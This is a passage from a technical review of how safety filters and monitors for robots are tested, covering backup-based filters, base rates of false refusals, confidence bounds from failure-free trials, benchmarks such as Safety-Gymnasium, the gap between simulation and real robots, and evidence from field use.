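Engineers can also compare filters by mapping the states in which each one does not override the nominal policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) does this for three filters that rely on a fallback policy. One of them, model predictive shielding, checks a single plan, in which the robot follows the nominal policy until the next decision and then switches to the fallback. Another, gatekeeper, tries many switching times and keeps the latest safe one.

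Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s on a good floor, 2 m from a lane that is 4 m wide. A forklift will drive along the lane in 4 seconds. The fallback is to brake.

| Cart holds its speed for | Then stops after a total of | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2 m, at the edge of the lane | Yes |
| 0.5 s | 3 m, in the lane | No |
| 1.5 s | 5 m, in the lane | No |
| 2.5 s | 7 m, beyond the lane | Yes |

If the cart decides every half second, model predictive shielding checks only the 0.5-second plan, so it makes the cart brake. Gatekeeper also finds the 2.5-second plan, in which the cart leaves the lane about a second before the forklift arrives, so it lets the cart continue. The researchers prove that gatekeeper lets the nominal policy continue wherever model predictive shielding does, and sometimes where it does not. They attribute many unnecessary interventions to the fact that such filters check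 the fallback manoeuvre, even when the nominal policy would have remained safe.

The third filter uses the predicted fallback path to build control barrier conditions, then makes the smallest correction that satisfies them. To compare all three filters, the researchers simulated a moving point from starting positions 1 m apart and marked which runs stayed safe. They could also draw the exact boundary of the safe set because the system has only four state variables. A map like this shows where a filter fails or is too cautious, which an average over random runs would not show.

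### When hazards are rare

Test designers usually include many hazards, but hazards may be rare in normal use. The table shows results for the same monitor, which misses 2% of hazards and refuses 16% of safe actions, on 100,000 actions in two settings. The share of hazards in the right-hand column is roughly the same as in the maze recordings.

| | 1 hazard per 1,000 actions | 17 hazards per 100 actions |
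|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 100 | 17,000 |
| Hazards accepted | 2 | 340 |
| Hazards refused | 98 | 16,660 |
| Safe actions refused | 15,984 | 13,280 |
| Share of refusals that were correct | 0.6% | 56% |

The monitor is equally good in both settings, but where hazards are rare, more than 99% of its refusals are mistakes. If the cart makes a decision every half second, 100,000 actions take about 14 hours, and the monitor refuses an action unnecessarily every three seconds on average. For half of the refusals to be correct, the false refusal rate would have to fall from 16% to about 0.1%.

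Overall accuracy is misleading when hazards are rare. Under those conditions, this monitor judges 84% of actions correctly, while one that accepts every action, and so misses every hazard, would be right 99.9% of the time. A test report should therefore give the miss rate and the false refusal rate separately, along with how common hazards are where the monitor will be used.

### How much a clean record proves

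If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate when no trial fails. For 20 trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. For larger n, it is approximately 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
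| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 150 trials raises the limit from 2% to about 3%. The uncertainty is very large in small tests. With Li's best filters, the real robot collided in one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate from 0.3% to 45%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Suppose engineers run a robot 15 times in each of ten rooms without a failure. If the layout of the room largely determines the outcome, they learn little more about an eleventh room from the 150 trials than they would from ten, and the failure rate there could still be about 26%. Engineers who want to know how well a monitor works in new surroundings should therefore test it in many different places, even if this means fewer runs in each.

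### Grid worlds

Grid worlds are small enough for researchers to calculate the exact risk of every action, so they are well suited to checking whether a shield does what its designers proved it would. In some, such as the three tasks in MASA's *Safety Gridworlds*, an agent can often earn more reward by approaching or triggering something unsafe. These are harder tests because the agent has a reason to keep proposing the actions that the monitor should block.

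Engineers learn much less from grid worlds about how a monitor gets its information. In Pranger and Könighofer's lava and adversary tasks, the shield's model matches the task exactly, as in the drone demonstrations, and the shield receives the agent's exact position. To test how errors in the model affect a shield, researchers could compute the shield for a 10% chance of slipping, then raise the chance to 30% only in the task. MiniGridSafe can also make an agent repeat its last action at random, which would test how well a shield works with unreliable controls.

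### Safety-Gymnasium

Many tests of learned robots use *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which extends an earlier OpenAI benchmark. Simulated robots reach goals, press buttons, push boxes, drive in circles or run as fast as they can. They earn reward for the task and incur a separate "cost" for unsafe behaviour, such as entering a hazardous area, touching a pillar or knocking a vase. Some objects, called gremlins, move around. Some versions of the benchmark give the robot only camera images.

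Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation describes three levels of the Goal task. The first has no dangers. The second has eight hazardous areas and one vase, which the robot can touch without penalty. The third has ten hazardous areas and ten vases, and touching a vase is penalized. On the second and third levels, the robot receives 16 distance readings each for the goal, the hazardous areas and the vases, so the correct verdict for the same readings can differ between these levels. For example, a monitor that keeps the robot away from the vase on the second level blocks safe actions.

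The cost of entering a hazardous area depends on how far in the robot goes. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* documentation gives it as

cost = c(r − d),

where r is the radius of the area, d is the robot's distance from its centre and c is a constant. With r = 0.3 m and c = 1, a step at the centre costs 0.3 and a step 0.2 m from the centre costs 0.1. One step through the middle therefore costs as much as three steps nearer the edge. The areas have no physical substance, so the robot can drive through them and continue its run, which it couldn't do after a serious crash.

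Safety-Gymnasium changes its layout at random, which makes it useful for testing whether a monitor can respond to dangers in new places. It is less useful for testing whether a monitor can recognise those dangers, because each simulated lidar detects only one kind of object and ignores the rest, according to the *Objects* documentation. A real lidar measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam and doesn't label it as a vase or a wall.

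The speed tasks are an even weaker test of whether a monitor represents the robot's surroundings. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation, their cost is 1 when the robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise, so a monitor that reads only the agent's state could score perfectly on them.

Using the same benchmark also doesn't make results comparable. Oh and colleagues used Safety-Gymnasium to test filters meant to prevent every violation. Most of the ProSh tests allowed an average cost of 10, and Kwon and colleagues varied the physics and gave every violation a cost of 1. Ji and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 16 algorithms on 54 tasks, but they compared ways of training an agent rather than monitors that check its actions.

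### Simulated and real robots

More detailed simulators include friction, balance and realistic images, and they let researchers repeat dangerous situations thousands of times. They also contain simplifications that can favour one monitor over another. Li reconstructed a laboratory from video to produce convincing camera images, but the simulated lidar measured only the obstacles, not the laboratory behind them.

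The simulation predicted the lidar filter's performance much better than the camera filter's. Before Li adapted the filters to real recordings, the collision rate was slightly higher on the real robot than in simulation when the filter used lidar, and far higher when it used the camera. The real layouts were also harder, and there were only ten of them, so real images may not explain the whole increase. A camera-based monitor tested in simulation still needs a hardware test before anyone relies on it.

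Hardware tests include real sensor noise, delays and stumbles, but they rarely cover many surroundings. Li's ten real layouts all had the same type of obstacle in the robot's way. Placing an obstacle there is an efficient way to find misses, but it is little help in estimating how often the filter would interfere in an empty room. Li also tested that case in simulation, where about 10% of runs had no obstacle.

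### Stress tests that change one thing at a time

A stress test makes conditions harder until the monitor starts to fail. It is most informative when researchers vary the surroundings, the nominal policy and the sensors one at a time. Otherwise, they can't tell which change caused a failure.

When Kwon and colleagues tested unfamiliar physics, they also added obstacles in three of the four tasks. A rise in violations in those tasks could mean that the shield misjudged the grip or that the robot had less room. Testing the new physics and the new obstacles separately, and then together, would show which change the shield can't handle.

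Heck and colleagues varied the nominal policy by testing each shield with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices and an agent that chose at random, each at three safety limits. The greedy agent is the most demanding test of whether a shield prevents failures. The timid agent is more useful for finding false refusals, because the shield should allow most of the actions it proposes. Kim, Corsi and colleagues went further by cutting off a policy's lidar data but leaving the shield's intact, which separated the shield's performance from the policy's.

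Sensor tests matter because most filters assume they receive the correct state. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) tests a filter on a simulated aircraft that has to stay on a runway while a neural network estimates its position from images. The images were altered slightly to mislead the network. From one starting position, the aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter.

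The filter works out every position and heading that could have produced the image, given a limit on how much each pixel may differ from the true one. It then accepts a steering command only if it is safe for all of them. This takes about 0.03 seconds, fast enough for an aircraft that steers every 0.1 seconds. The guarantee requires known limits on the changes to the image and on the network's normal error, and glare on a wet runway could exceed both.

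Random tests can miss failures that a deliberate search would find. In *Not an Accident* (2026), adversarial testing led to failures with all seven safety filters it covered, in simulation and on a humanoid robot.

### From random actions to planned ones

Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, but a planner chooses actions to reach a goal, which can change which hazards the monitor encounters.

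Suppose a monitor misses 1% of hazards near walls and 15% of hazards near a block. If one in 14 calibration hazards involves the block, the average miss rate is

(13/14) × 1% + (1/14) × 15% = 2%.

The monitor meets a 2% target. But if the shortest route to the goal runs past the block, half of the hazards the planner proposes may involve the block. The miss rate would then be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 15% = 8%, although neither the monitor nor its threshold has changed.

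The actions in the calibration data can also differ from those the planner proposes. In the maze, the planner repeats the same push five times in each action. If the five pushes in a random action are independent, they often partly cancel out, so strong movements in one direction are much rarer in the calibration data than in the planner's proposals.

Repeated attempts create another problem. Suppose that 90% of the available actions in some situation are hazards, and a planner keeps proposing new ones at random until the monitor accepts one. With a 2% miss rate and 16% false refusals, the probability that the accepted action is a hazard is

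(0.9 × 0.02)/(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.84) ≈ 18%.

The 2% applies to each hazardous proposal, so it doesn't limit the risk of the action the monitor finally allows. In the maze, the ball brakes after every refusal, which avoids immediate retries, but the planner can then try again with a new plan.

Engineers could instead calibrate on hazards that the planner proposes. Even this may not be enough, because the filter's interventions change which situations the robot reaches and therefore what the planner proposes next. Engineers would have to include the filter in the calibration runs and repeat them after any major change to the planner.

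### Evidence from everyday use

Most of the hardware evidence for these monitors comes from tens or at most a few hundred short trials set up by researchers. These trials are weak evidence of how a monitor will perform over months of ordinary work, as floors wear, sensors get dirty and people behave unexpectedly. *Not an Accident* reports that safety filters have entered pilot deployments in large industries, but deployment alone doesn't show that the filters prevent accidents.

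A useful field record would give the operating hours, the conditions, and the number of interventions and accidents. It would also include a review of a sample of interventions to estimate how many were necessary. An operator needs about 3,000 hours without an accident, or four months of continuous use, to show with 95% confidence that a monitor allows fewer than one accident per 1,000 hours.

The record also has to identify who or what proposed the actions. A monitor that takes over from a human pilot in an emergency may rarely face a hazard, and the pilot can respond to the takeover by changing course. A learned controller might propose the same dangerous action again at the next step, or reach situations that a trained pilot would avoid. Years of safe flights with human pilots would be good evidence that the monitor models the aircraft accurately and seldom interferes without reason, but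 much weaker evidence about its miss rate with a learned controller.
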